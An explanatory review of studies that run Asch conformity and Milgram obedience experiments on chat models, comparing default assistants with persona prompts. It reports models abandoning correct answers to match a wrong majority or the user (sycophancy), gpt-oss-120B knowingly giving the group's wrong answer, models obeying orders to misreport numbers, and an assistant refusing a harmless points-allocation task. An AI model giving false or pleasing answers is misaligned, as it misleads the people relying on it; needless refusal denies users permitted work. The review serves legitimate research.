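# The unprompted AI assistant as one more simulated character in conformity and obedience studies

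## The experiments, the human norms and the assistant without a persona

Conformity and obedience experiments in social psychology measure how often people give way to others against their own judgement or conscience. Two American studies became classics. In Solomon Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), college students compared the lengths of lines after a group of their peers had called out an obviously wrong answer. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), a man in a laboratory coat ordered adults to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. A large share of people gave way in each study.

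Researchers now run versions of the conformity and obedience experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The researcher describes the scene in writing and reads the model's reply. Very often the researcher also tells the model to answer as a particular character, such as a retired farmer from Osaka or an anxious and agreeable young man. Results from models with an assigned character mostly show how well a model imitates people.

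Most users meet a chatbot as the default assistant, with no assigned persona. This assistant may be one more character in these experiments, with a temperament that could be ranked from meek to stubborn, or it may be something else. On one account of language models, the assistant is itself a character that the model simulates. Its behavior is hard to predict because developers train assistants to be helpful and follow instructions, which ought to make them pliable, but also to be accurate and refuse harmful requests, which ought to make them less so. Published rates of giving way range from zero to well above the human rate.

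Conformity, obedience and sycophancy differ in who applies the pressure. Conformity means adopting the answer of a majority of peers, here usually a wrong one. Obedience means carrying out an authority's order, here usually a harmful one. Sycophancy, a term from chatbot research, means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, argue that conformity and sycophancy probably have separate causes. The people whose preferences shape a model's training tend to favour answers that agree with them, so training can reward flattering the user. It does not reward agreeing with a peer who appears in the prompt, because that peer is a third party.

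That argument is sensible, but the separation is less clear in a chat window than in a laboratory. Asch's majority and Milgram's experimenter were people in the room. In Soffer and colleagues' set-up, a single user message contains the question and the peers' answers, so a model that goes along with seven wrong participants could be deferring to them or to the user who reported their answers. Similarly, an experimenter's order typed in by the user is both an authority's command and a user's request.

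### The line task

Asch assembled a group of young men in a classroom for what looked like a test of visual discrimination. The experimenter put up two cards, one with a single line and one with three lines numbered 1 to 3, and each man in turn called out the number of the line that matched the single line. All but one of the men were confederates who had rehearsed, and the first to speak had the prearranged answers on a small card. The real subject sat in the second-to-last seat, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn.

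The session had 18 comparisons. On six of them, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which gave them some credibility. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. The error was easy to see, ranging from three quarters of an inch to an inch and three quarters on lines between three and eight inches long. Nobody argued with the subject or stared at him. The experimenter wrote down each answer without showing surprise and went on to the next pair of cards.

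Asch ran this experiment on 123 students from three colleges, and they gave a wrong answer on 36.8 percent of the critical trials. A control group of 37 students, who wrote their judgements down privately, erred on 0.7 percent. Soffer and colleagues give a figure of about 32 percent for Asch's earlier report of 1951, which is also the baseline in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues. So the human norm for conformity, meaning the rate that human participants show in the corresponding experiment, is between 32 and 37 percent with the classic procedure.

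The average describes very few of the students. Twenty-nine of the 123 never gave in, six gave in all twelve times, and the rest were spread across the range in between. Errors also varied by trial, with 17 percent of subjects wrong on the first critical trial and 54 percent on the fourth. Asch stressed that most answers were correct in spite of the group, but textbooks have tended to emphasize the conformity instead. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 mentioned the 75 percent of subjects who gave in at least once, while none mentioned the 95 percent who resisted at least once.

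### The shock procedure

Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, through newspaper advertisements and direct mail, for a supposed study of memory at Yale. Each arrived with a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working with the experimenter. The two drew slips to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips were marked "Teacher". The experimenter strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and gave the real subject a 45-volt sample shock to convince him that the machine was real.

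The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked "XXX". The teacher read out word pairs, tested the learner on them, and gave a shock for each wrong answer, announcing the voltage first and moving up one switch every time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to each right one. He made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and was silent from then on. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

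If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four prods to use in order. He first asked the teacher to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused could stop, and Milgram classed him as defiant. Only a man who pressed all 30 switches counted as obedient.

In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 men, or 65 percent, continued to the maximum shock. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped after 300, four after 315, and the other five by 375. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they guessed that 1.2 percent would reach the end. Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their nails into their flesh, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter.

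The choice of score matters a good deal when comparing a machine with these men. In the same 40 sessions, the average subject stopped at the 27th switch, or 405 volts, which is 90 percent of the way up the panel. If each step up the panel counts as one order, including any prods, the men carried out 1,080 of 1,094 orders, or nearly 99 percent. All three percentages are correct, but people usually quote only the 65 percent as the human norm, and a model's rate is comparable with it only if the model, too, had to go all the way to count as obedient.

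### Why the human norms are not constants

Conformity varies with time and place. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments with the line task, covering 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people value the group more relative to the individual. Results also vary widely between individual studies. One British team could not reproduce the effect with students around 1980 and called Asch's result a "child of its time", while other European teams in the same decade found rates close to his. Some of this variation is noise. Bond and Smith put the 95 percent confidence interval around Asch's 1952 error rate at plus or minus 10 percentage points. On that evidence, a model that conforms on 30 or 40 percent of trials is hard to tell apart from people.

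In the standard meta-analysis, Bond and Smith left out experiments in which participants only learned what earlier participants had supposedly answered, because they wanted a majority that was physically present. A language model typically gets a written list of earlier participants' answers, so the excluded experiments are the closest human counterpart to the machine version. Bond and Smith also cite evidence that face-to-face groups produce more conformity than groups that a subject in a booth knows only through false feedback. If that carries over, a third is probably too high a benchmark for a written list of answers.

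Milgram's obedience rate varies even more, and the 65 percent figure comes from only one version of his experiment. *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching chapter by Uzelac and Yang, gives a range of 0 to 92.5 percent across his variations, which changed factors such as the distance to the victim and whether the experimenter was present. The average over all of them was about 43 percent. Anyone who describes a scene to a model therefore chooses a point in that range, perhaps unintentionally.

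Nobody can ethically repeat the full procedure today, so Jerry Burger's partial replication of 2009 stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out in the version he copied. Most of Milgram's subjects who passed that point went on to the end. Burger screened out vulnerable volunteers and told the others several times that they could leave and keep the money. According to Uzelac and Yang, 70 percent were ready to go on past 150 volts, against 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that obedience had not collapsed in half a century. But no one in Burger's study had the chance to reach 450 volts, so it did not retest Milgram's figure of 65 percent.

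The most recent criticism comes from David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, who used 136 audio recordings from four of Milgram's conditions to check whether the teachers had followed the whole procedure: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock, and read out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that no fully obedient subject did so throughout. Obedient subjects broke the rules in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, while subjects who eventually quit broke them in 30.6 percent of the sequences before they refused. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, cites the same paper on how often subjects read the next question over the learner's cries, which made another wrong answer almost certain. When the learner was protesting, obedient subjects did this 28.7 percent of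 the time and the others 9.4 percent.

We can't tell from the tapes why the men followed the procedure so sloppily. Either panic or a wish to get it over with would produce the same result. But the tapes do weaken the case for reading the 65 percent as a measure of how faithfully people follow instructions, because it counts men who kept pressing the switch while doing the rest of the task badly. A language model that reads out every word pair and announces every voltage up to 450 volts gets the same score for rather different behaviour.

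### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of web pages, books and code. It does not consistently speak as any one character. Given the opening of a transcript from Asch's classroom, it will continue the transcript, writing the subject's reply and quite possibly the experimenter's next line.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations in which an assistant answers well, then on human preferences between pairs of answers, and also with rewards for finishing tasks correctly. The network still predicts text, but after a question it now reliably produces a reply in the assistant's manner.

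The chat template is a fixed layout that the software applies to every conversation before the model receives it. It puts markers around each message to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and it ends with the marker that opens an assistant's turn, so whatever the model predicts next counts as the assistant's answer. Most templates also have a slot at the top for a system prompt, a standing instruction that normally comes from the company running the service and that the user often doesn't see.

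A persona is a character that the system prompt or the user's message assigns to the model. Demographic personas state an age, gender, race or culture. Trait personas state a temperament, such as "agreeable" or "stubborn". The unprompted assistant is a post-trained chat model that gets the task without a persona.

### What "no persona" can mean

Researchers who report a condition without a persona have set it up in several different ways. The strictest version supplies no system prompt and puts only the task in the user's message, but the model's chat template may still add a default prompt. The template that ships with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for instance, fills in a missing system prompt with a line that gives the model's name and maker and describes it as a helpful assistant.

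Other researchers write "You are a helpful assistant" themselves. This line is so conventional that it hardly looks like a choice, and it probably stays close to what post-training has already instilled. But it still names a role and presents helpfulness as the virtue of that role, which could affect the results of an experiment on compliance.

A third practice departs further from the ordinary assistant by casting the model as a study participant. In the baseline that Soffer and colleagues call identity-neutral, the system prompt opens with "You are participating in a study about answering multiple-choice questions" and closes with a request for precise and confident judgements. The label fits their purpose, because they were studying the effects of group membership and the baseline mentions no groups. The baseline is less suitable for showing where the assistant falls when it has no character,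 because a study participant is a role, and usually a human one in the text that a model has learned from. Soffer and colleagues themselves suggest that models may take the unlabelled peers in this condition for humans. The request for confidence might also make the model slightly more resistant to the majority.

In the same experiments, 12 chat models faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, and the models adopted it on 13.3 percent of trials in the baseline. The rate was 16.4 percent when a sentence put the model in "Group Blue" and labels put the peers there too, and 4.2 percent when the peers belonged to "Group Green" instead. These prompts changed the description of the peers as well as that of the model, so they don't isolate the effect of a role. But meaningless colour labels cut conformity by about two thirds, so it would be odd to assume that "you are a participant"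 or "you are a helpful assistant" has no effect.

A strict no-persona condition is even harder to achieve in obedience experiments, because someone has to be the teacher. A prompt that puts the model in that position gives it a role to play, whatever the system prompt contains. Researchers must separately decide whether to name Milgram's experiment in the prompt, which can change the result.

### Counting how often a model yields

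The yielding rate is the share of trials in which a subject gives in to pressure from peers, an authority or a user. It is easy to measure when people judge the lengths of lines, because almost nobody makes mistakes on that task alone. It is harder to measure in language models, because they also get questions wrong without any pressure, so the majority may not have influenced a wrong answer that matches its own.

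Soffer and colleagues handle this by asking every question twice, in separate conversations. The model first answers alone. Only the questions it gets right go on to the second round, where the wrong answers of seven peers come before its turn. Then:

yielding rate = (trials where the model switches to the majority's wrong answer) / (trials on questions it answered correctly alone)

If a model switches from the correct answer to a wrong answer other than the majority's, the question counts in the denominator of the yielding rate but not in the numerator. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right alone, and under pressure gives the majority's answer on 30 of the 100. If it had missed 20 of those 30 when alone, it abandoned a correct answer on only 10 of 70. Its yielding rate is then about 14 percent, compared with the 30 percent found by counting every answer that matches the majority's.

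The filter is imperfect because a model that guesses among three options will be right a third of the time, and it is easily persuaded to abandon a lucky guess. Weak models will therefore look somewhat more conformist than they are. Harmful orders have no correct answer to filter on, and the nearest equivalent is to check whether the model would take the harmful action without an order.

To compare the unprompted assistant with assigned characters, it helps to have a single number for where it falls among them. Call it the position score:

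position score = (assistant's rate − lowest persona's rate) / (highest persona's rate − lowest persona's rate)

A score of 0 means the assistant yields as often as the most resistant persona, and a score of 1 means it yields as often as the most pliable. In an invented experiment, a "stubborn" persona yields on 10 percent of trials, an "agreeable" one yields on 50 percent, and several others fall in between. If the assistant yields on 20 percent, its score is (20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.25, inside the range and toward the stubborn end. If it yields on 4 percent, its score is (4 − 10) / (50 − 10) = −0.15, and it is more resistant than any persona in the experiment. The human norm can go on the same scale, where Asch's 36.8 percent would score 0.67.

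The score depends on which personas the researchers tried, and a single extreme one can widen the range enough to include an assistant that would otherwise fall outside it. The score doesn't measure the absolute level, so it has to be reported with the raw rates. It also becomes meaningless when the personas barely differ. If the lowest rate is 10 percent and the highest is 12, an assistant at 16 percent gets a score of 3, even though it is only four points above the highest persona. Chance alone can also produce a range. Eight personas that all truly yield on 20 percent of trials, with 50 questions each, will typically show a lowest rate near 12 percent and a highest near 28.

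### Why many runs are not many people

Whether repeated runs of one model differ depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Soffer and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always chooses the most probable next word. Repeating a trial at that setting returns essentially the same answer every time, so a hundred repeats carry about as much information as one and can't be treated as a hundred participants. Getting more information requires a new question or a new wording of the old one.

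At higher temperatures the answers vary, but only because each is a new random draw from the same distribution. People also differ from one another in how likely they are to conform. If each of Asch's 123 students had simply had a 36.8 percent chance of giving in on each of the twelve critical trials, the expected number who never gave in would be about half a person, and practically no one would have given in every time. In fact, 29 never gave in and 6 always did. A model with a fixed 36.8 percent chance would match the human average exactly but not the distribution, because the students were a mixture of firm resisters, habitual yielders and people in the middle.

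More runs shrink the error bar only around that one model's rate with that one wording, so they don't support a claim about language models in general. For such a claim, the model is the better unit of analysis, and Soffer and colleagues run their statistical tests across their 12 models. But 12 is a small sample, and the models aren't independent. They come from just three families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), and all date from 2024 and early 2025, well behind current systems. The smallest Llama conformed on 40.8 percent of baseline trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9 percent. Without the smallest Llama, the average drops from 13.3 percent to about 11.

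Researchers use personas partly to restore the missing variety, by asking one model to answer as many different people. The model's answers do vary, but the variation comes from the descriptions the researcher chose and whatever the model has learned about how such people behave, so it can't substitute for the variation among Asch's students.

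## Conformity experiments: the assistant against people and trait personas

Chat models with no assigned character usually give in to a wrong majority less often than Asch's students did, provided that the question is in text and they can answer it correctly on their own. But some models go along with the group nearly every time, and a few do so in one experiment but rarely in another, so the task and the wording of the prompt must account for much of the difference.

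### Written questions

Soffer and colleagues found an average conformity rate of 13.3 percent in their identity-neutral baseline, less than half the human norm. The nine tasks covered a typed version of Asch's line comparison, science questions at school and college level, and multi-step deduction puzzles. The models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and were instructed to answer with only a letter. When they were instructed to reason before giving the letter, the average dropped to 6.7 percent.

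Conformity also fell as model size increased. On eight of the nine tasks, the two smallest models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), conformed on 27.8 percent of trials. The six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters conformed on 10.4 percent, and the four larger ones on 7.1 percent. With reasoning, those four conformed on 2.6 percent.

In another condition, Soffer and colleagues came close to assigning the assistant its own character by adding a sentence that told the model it was an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and some humans. The models then conformed on 17.4 percent of trials when the peers who gave wrong answers were labeled "AI assistant" and on 11.8 percent when they were labeled "human participant". The first rate is significantly higher than the baseline, while the second is lower but not significantly so. Both are far below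 the human rate.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found even less conformity with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models. Three open-weight models did the conformity task: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Five scripted peers entered the same wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model answered. In the plainest condition, the system prompt had no persona and presented the line comparison as a routine group task.

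None of the three models yielded on any of the 120 trials. Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, in case the models knew the original too well, and the highest yielding rate in that version was 0.9 percent. Zero out of 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, a tenth of the human norm. However, that interval assumes the trials are independent, and they are repeated runs over a small set of items.

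### Models that yield more than people

Other experiments have found higher rates. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning problems. The system prompt was the conventional "You are a helpful assistant". When six peers answered wrongly before the model's turn, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 9.2 percent of the answers it had got right alone, and Qwen2 7B abandoned 95.3 percent.

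Small models account for most of the extreme figures. The largest models in the five main families averaged 23.5 percent, and only one, Gemma 2 27B at 39.7 percent, was above the human norm. These rates also slightly overstate conformity, because Weng and colleagues counted every switch from a right answer to a wrong one, even when no peer had proposed that wrong answer.

The same five models had an average conformity rate of 31.3 percent when the peers answered correctly for several rounds and then gave a wrong answer. The average was 47.2 percent when the peers were wrong for several rounds and then gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues also call the second figure a conformity rate, but a model that rejects its peers' correct answer is going against the group, so that figure shouldn't be compared with Asch's results.

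Models conformed almost totally on image tasks. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave 12 open-weight vision models a picture with a reference line, colour patch or box of dots, and asked which of two alternatives matched it. The prompt assigned no character. It listed the replies of up to ten earlier participants, in phrases such as "I'm going with B", and asked for a single letter. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter and kept only pictures on which it was certain of the right letter without seeing other replies.

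With people, conformity levels off after three or four peers. Most of these models kept conforming more as the group grew, and some became almost certain to give the wrong answer, a rate of conformity well above the human norm. The models answered the same questions easily on their own.

All of these models are well behind current systems. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six frontier models, two versions each of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini. Each trial in the prompt condition used a new chat with one user message, no persona, and default settings apart from the temperature, which is about as close to the ordinary assistant as an experiment can get.

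The test used ten sentences with a missing word, like those in old American college-entrance tests. Each model first filled the blank 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose among four options, 100 times alone and 100 times at each group size after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the same less-favoured word. One sentence described hikers drawn by stories of a view, with the adjective for the view missing. Choosing alone, GPT-6 Sol always took "breathtaking" over "spectacular". It switched in 9 of 100 trials after one participant had picked "spectacular", in 99 after two had, and in all 100 after five had.

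On average, ten participants moved the models 49 percentage points toward a word the models already used some of the time. The shift was 30 points toward a near-synonym of the model's favourite word that the model had never written, 24 points toward a looser synonym, and zero toward a word far off in meaning. No number of participants got GPT-6 Sol to call the view "obstructed" or a surprisingly good soup "disgusting". The shift toward the models' own favoured words ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

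These shifts can't be compared directly with Asch's 37 percent, since a person who says "spectacular" because five others did has made no mistake and loses nothing by agreeing. The closest match to Asch's plainly wrong line is a word far off in meaning. For such words, the frontier models show essentially no conformity, which is below the human norm, but they readily follow the group when its answer is as good as their own.

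The highest conformity rates across a whole set of models come from an experiment that doesn't include the unprompted assistant. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put groups of 20 named, simulated people into discussions of a policy such as a return to the office. In each group, 16 privately opposed the policy and had a goal of fitting in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of these dissenters conformed in public. The range was still 52 to 92 percent when YS removed the goal and a statement that everyone else seemed supportive.

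Even the stripped prompt assigns a name and an opinion, so the conformity rate is for assigned characters. The scoring is also lenient, because a neutral remark counts as conforming. A person who privately opposes a policy but says something bland in a meeting hasn't conformed as Asch's subjects did. No human group did the same task. The experiment is useful here mostly because it shares two models with PsyAgentBench. With the stripped prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed at 83.5 percent and Llama 3.3 70B at 52.4 percent, while both were at zero in Bose's plain line task.

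### Why the rates vary so much

Task difficulty explains much of the conformity. Soffer and colleagues ranked their nine tasks by how often other models failed them, and found that a model typically conformed most on the hardest ones. The six models that could solve at least 70 percent of the questions on their own conformed on 10.4 percent of trials. Bellina and colleagues controlled difficulty exactly by changing how close the wrong colour was to the right one. In their main test model, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. People also conform more on harder tasks, which is often reasonable because other people's answers are better evidence when one's own judgement is unreliable.

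Two tasks with the same name can differ in difficulty because of their format. Llama 3.1 8B took part in two experiments with lines. It never conformed in Bose's experiment. In Soffer and colleagues' version, five models conformed on more than 32 percent of trials. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Llama 3.1 8B must be one of them because only five of the 12 models are that small. Soffer and colleagues drew each line as a row of equals signs, and the smallest models, working alone, picked the matching row from three options only 48 percent of the time. Bose's transcripts mention a line of "15 units", which suggests that the prompt stated the lengths as numbers. Matching 15 to 15 is trivial, so the two experiments probably gave the model very different tasks.

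Difficulty can't explain the results with pictures, because the models were certain of those answers when alone. These models may give pictures less weight than words. The peers' replies are text and repeat the answer letter, while the evidence against them has to come from the image. Having two answer choices may also matter, since any probability the right answer loses goes to the majority's answer. None of the experiments separates these explanations by running the same questions in both formats.

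Reasoning usually lowers conformity, but not always. In Soffer and colleagues' study, it halved average conformity and reduced the number of models above the human norm on the line task from five to two. Weng and colleagues similarly asked models to double-check their answers. After rounds that built some trust in the peers, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 44.4 to 22.8 percent, but Qwen2 72B's rose from 30.5 to 45.0. Because the request to double-check comes from the user, a model may take it as a hint that its first answer was wrong, which would make this partly a test of sycophancy.

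Small changes in wording have large effects on conformity. Soffer and colleagues labeled peers as "safety-aligned" or not safety-aligned, told some models that they were safety-aligned themselves, and sometimes had one peer give the right answer. Average conformity ranged from 0.3 to 35.9 percent across these combinations, although the questions stayed the same and most or all of the peers still gave the same wrong answer. In Bellina and colleagues' experiments, most models conformed more when a sentence in the prompt told them that others would see their answer. For Gemma 3 27B, the difference was nearly 20 percent.

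No single conformity rate therefore describes "the assistant". On easy written questions with a clear answer, the evidence suggests that both old and new models conform much less than people do. Small models can conform much more than people on hard questions, and vision models can do so even on easy pictures.

### Telling the model which experiment it is in

Language models are trained on text about Asch's experiments, so a model that conforms to a wrong majority may just be reproducing a famous result. Bose designed PsyAgentBench to check this. Every experiment has a blind version, which describes an ordinary task, and a named version, in which the system prompt identifies the experiment, for instance by telling the model it is participating in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. Each version comes with textbook or invented material, and with no persona, an agreeable one or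 a disagreeable one.

Naming the experiment made no difference to the two Llama models, whose conformity rates stayed within a percentage point of zero. It raised gpt-oss-120B's rate from 0 to 83.3 percent with lines and to 39.2 percent with invented symbols. The model was not simply confused about the lines, because in the transcripts where it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group's consensus anyway.

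The objection is right about the 83.3 percent figure, which appears only when the experiment is named and halves when the material is unfamiliar. The figure is also more than double Asch's, so the model isn't reproducing his statistic. It looks more like the model is imitating the conforming subject in a textbook summary, who always gives in. Besides recognizing the experiment, a model trained to follow instructions could take the word "conformity" in "conformity experiment" as a request. Bose points out that a false label would help to tell these explanations apart. If a model shown the line task under another experiment's name started to produce that experiment's effect, it would be following the label. Nobody has run this test on PsyAgentBench yet.

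The framing experiment in the same set is evidence against plain recall. Framing is the tendency to prefer a certain outcome over a gamble when a choice is worded as lives saved, and the gamble when it is worded as lives lost. In gpt-oss-120B, this effect too was nearly absent from blind prompts. When prompts included the name, the model chose the certain option more often under the "lives saved" wording, by 62 points in the textbook scenario and 79 points in an invented one. If the model were only reciting the textbook, the effect should have been larger in the textbook scenario. Bose notes that the model could still have learned the general pattern that such experiments are supposed to show. Each version also used only one scenario.

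The blind zeros may also be a product of recognition. A model might recognize the classic line-judging experiment and resist because it knows the right answer. This is unlikely, since conformity was just as rare with the invented symbols, but it remains possible because five peers who agree on an obvious mistake are suspicious in any setting. Recitation is a poor explanation for the high rates in the other experiments, because there is no famous result about choosing "spectacular" over "breathtaking", and BenchForm's questions don't involve judging lines.

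So the blind rate is the better estimate of how the ordinary assistant behaves, and the named rate shows how it plays a participant in Asch's experiment. The two rates differ by 83 points in gpt-oss-120B.

### The assistant between two personas

Bose's agreeable persona is a single sentence in the system prompt describing someone who is warm and cooperative and "values group harmony highly". The disagreeable one is skeptical, independent-minded and "comfortable disagreeing with others". Bose reports that the disagreeable persona eliminates conformity in all three models. If the disagreeable persona's conformity rate is zero, the position score is the assistant's rate divided by the agreeable persona's. The table gives the results for prompts that name the experiment.

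| Model and material | No persona (%) | Agreeable persona (%) | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, lines | 83.3 | 96.7 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B, invented symbols | 39.2 | 85.8 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, lines | 0.4 | 46.2 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, invented symbols | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lines | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, invented symbols | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.36 |

With lines, the same two sentences put the assistant near the pliable end in gpt-oss-120B and at the stubborn end in Llama 3.3 70B. The score mainly reflects how strongly each model reacts to the experiment's name and to the persona, so it doesn't show that one company built a meek assistant and the other a firm one. In gpt-oss-120B, the name already produces most of the conformity, and the agreeable sentence can add only 13 points before conformity reaches the ceiling. In Llama 3.3 70B, the name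 has no effect alone but produces 46 percent conformity when combined with the agreeable sentence.

It also varies within a single model. When symbols replace the lines, gpt-oss-120B's value moves from 0.86 to the middle of the range. The 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B is uninformative because it is based on a difference of about one percentage point between two rates near zero.

Blind prompts would be a fairer test of the ordinary assistant, but Bose reports the agreeable persona's rates only for named prompts. Since the assistant yields on 0 percent of blind trials with lines, it can't yield more often than any persona there. Its score there is 0, or undefined if the agreeable persona also never yields.

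In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues replaced the helpful-assistant line with three system prompts meant to encourage independent thinking. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone and still answered correctly after both kinds of misleading history. With the new prompts, this share rose from 28.6 to 40.0 percent in Llama 3 70B and from 57.6 to 68.6 percent in Qwen2 72B. The ordinary assistant was therefore less independent than a persona built for independence. The study did not include a persona built to conform, so the assistant's position score cannot be calculated.

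Bellina and colleagues also found that their main test model conformed most with peers who shared its assigned nationality, least with peers of another nationality, and somewhere in between when the prompt gave it none. But these differences depend on whether the model's nationality matches its peers', so they don't rank characters by how easily they conform.

### Trait personas as instructions

A sentence about valuing group harmony is almost an instruction to agree with the group. If the model is simply following that instruction, the two ends of the position score are "agree" and "disagree", and the assistant's place between them has little to do with temperament. Because of this objection, Bose describes all the persona results as effects of two particular sentences.

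The best evidence for the objection is an experiment on reciprocity. People who receive a small unrequested favour are more willing to grant a demanding request later. The agreeable persona granted the request 100 percent of the time and the disagreeable one almost never, with or without the favour. Bose calls this persona dominance, meaning that the persona determines the answer so completely that the experiment no longer measures the effect it was designed to measure. In the runs without a persona, the favour increased compliance in one version and reduced it in another.

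Other results fit less well. An order to agree should work about equally well with lines and with symbols, yet the agreeable persona's rate in Llama 3.3 70B fell from 46.2 percent with lines to 3.8 percent with symbols. Part of the explanation may be that the tasks weren't equally hard, since Llama made more mistakes on the symbols when alone, up to 10 percent. The personas also didn't control suggestibility in general. Neither persona produced a sunk-cost effect, the habit of continuing a bad project because of money already spent. This effect was essentially absent from gpt-oss-120B in every condition. The personas also had little effect on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. With or without a persona, anchoring was zero for facts the model knew and nearly total for invented quantities.

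The framing experiment gave the strangest result. In the named version with the textbook scenario, the effect was 62 points without a persona and 56 with the agreeable persona, but it reversed to minus 32 with the disagreeable one. The sentence describing the disagreeable persona doesn't mention risk. The model may have inferred a broader character from it, a contrarian who likes to gamble, or it may have read the sentence as an instruction to produce the opposite of the expected result in any named experiment.

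In these conformity experiments, a single sentence can take a model from no conformity to a great deal, and the same sentence has very different effects in different models. The results can't yet show that the model simulates an agreeable person. The obvious way to test this is to describe a persona through its behaviour in other situations, without any words for agreeing or disagreeing. Bose has specified this experiment but not run it.

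### Refusing to take part

In one experiment, on minimal groups, the assistant fell clearly outside the range between the two personas. The experiment divides people on a trivial basis, such as a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and tests whether they favour their own group when handing out points. Bose ran it only on gpt-oss-120B. With the experiment named and no persona, the model declined to divide the points in 23.8 percent of trials, often with a short apology. The agreeable persona declined in 2.5 percent and the disagreeable persona in 1.9 percent.

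If every trial without a refusal counts as compliance, the assistant complied 76.2 percent of the time and the personas 97.5 and 98.1 percent. The personas are less than a point apart, so a position score would be meaningless. The gap of about 21 points between the assistant and the personas is more informative. The assistant refused more often than either persona in all four combinations of named or blind prompts and real or invented groups. Its refusal rates ranged from 10.0 to 23.8 percent, compared with 0.0 to 4.4 percent for the personas.

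This request comes from the user, and no majority pushes the model toward a wrong answer, so it measures a different kind of yielding from the line task. The result is still a reason not to place the assistant somewhere between a meek character and a stubborn one. The stubborn persona seemed the most likely to refuse, but it complied almost every time. The refusals probably come from post-training, since dividing points by group looks a little like discrimination. Naming the study reduced refusals from 19.4 to 10.0 percent for groups formed by an explicit coin flip, perhaps because it made the exercise look harmless, but increased them from 14.4 to 23.8 percent for the painting groups.

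Refusals also distort what the experiment measures. Bose computed favouritism only from trials in which the model gave an allocation, which excluded nearly a quarter of the assistant's trials and almost none of the personas'. The assistant will look fairer than it is if the model tends to refuse where it would have been most biased, and less fair than it is if the model tends to refuse in the other cases. The remaining answers don't show which happened. Bose's software at first filed the refusals as unreadable output because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

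Two personas are too few to show that any assigned character would have the same effect. The sentences might reduce refusals because they give the model a character to play, or because of their particular wording. Bose suggests testing this with a persona that has a name but no traits.

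## Obedience experiments: the assistant as teacher and as agent

Assistants that have learned to decline harmful requests still get mixed results in obedience experiments, where the right response is to refuse. Some models never reach the end of the shock panel, while one team reports that 79 percent of its runs did, compared with 65 percent of participants in Milgram's standard procedure. The highest figures come from models that wrote about other people or were told to imagine being human. Models with less of a character to play mostly stop before the end. But when the order is to misreport a number rather than to hurt someone, models comply far more often than people do.

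### Simulated people with names

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, ran Milgram's procedure on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, but they weren't studying an assistant. Their prompt was the start of a document recording what a participant, such as Ms. Wagner or Mr. Lopez, did in a study of memory and learning. A program described the voltage and the learner's latest answer, and the model wrote what the participant did next. The same model then classified what it had written as a shock, a refusal or the end of the experiment.

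Of 100 simulated participants, 75 went on to 450 volts, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 men. With groups of that size, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Eighteen of the 25 who quit did so right after 300 volts, which was also the most common stopping point among Milgram's defiant subjects. The records include some invented details. In one, Ms. Wagner ends the experiment by pushing a red stop button that was not in the prompt.

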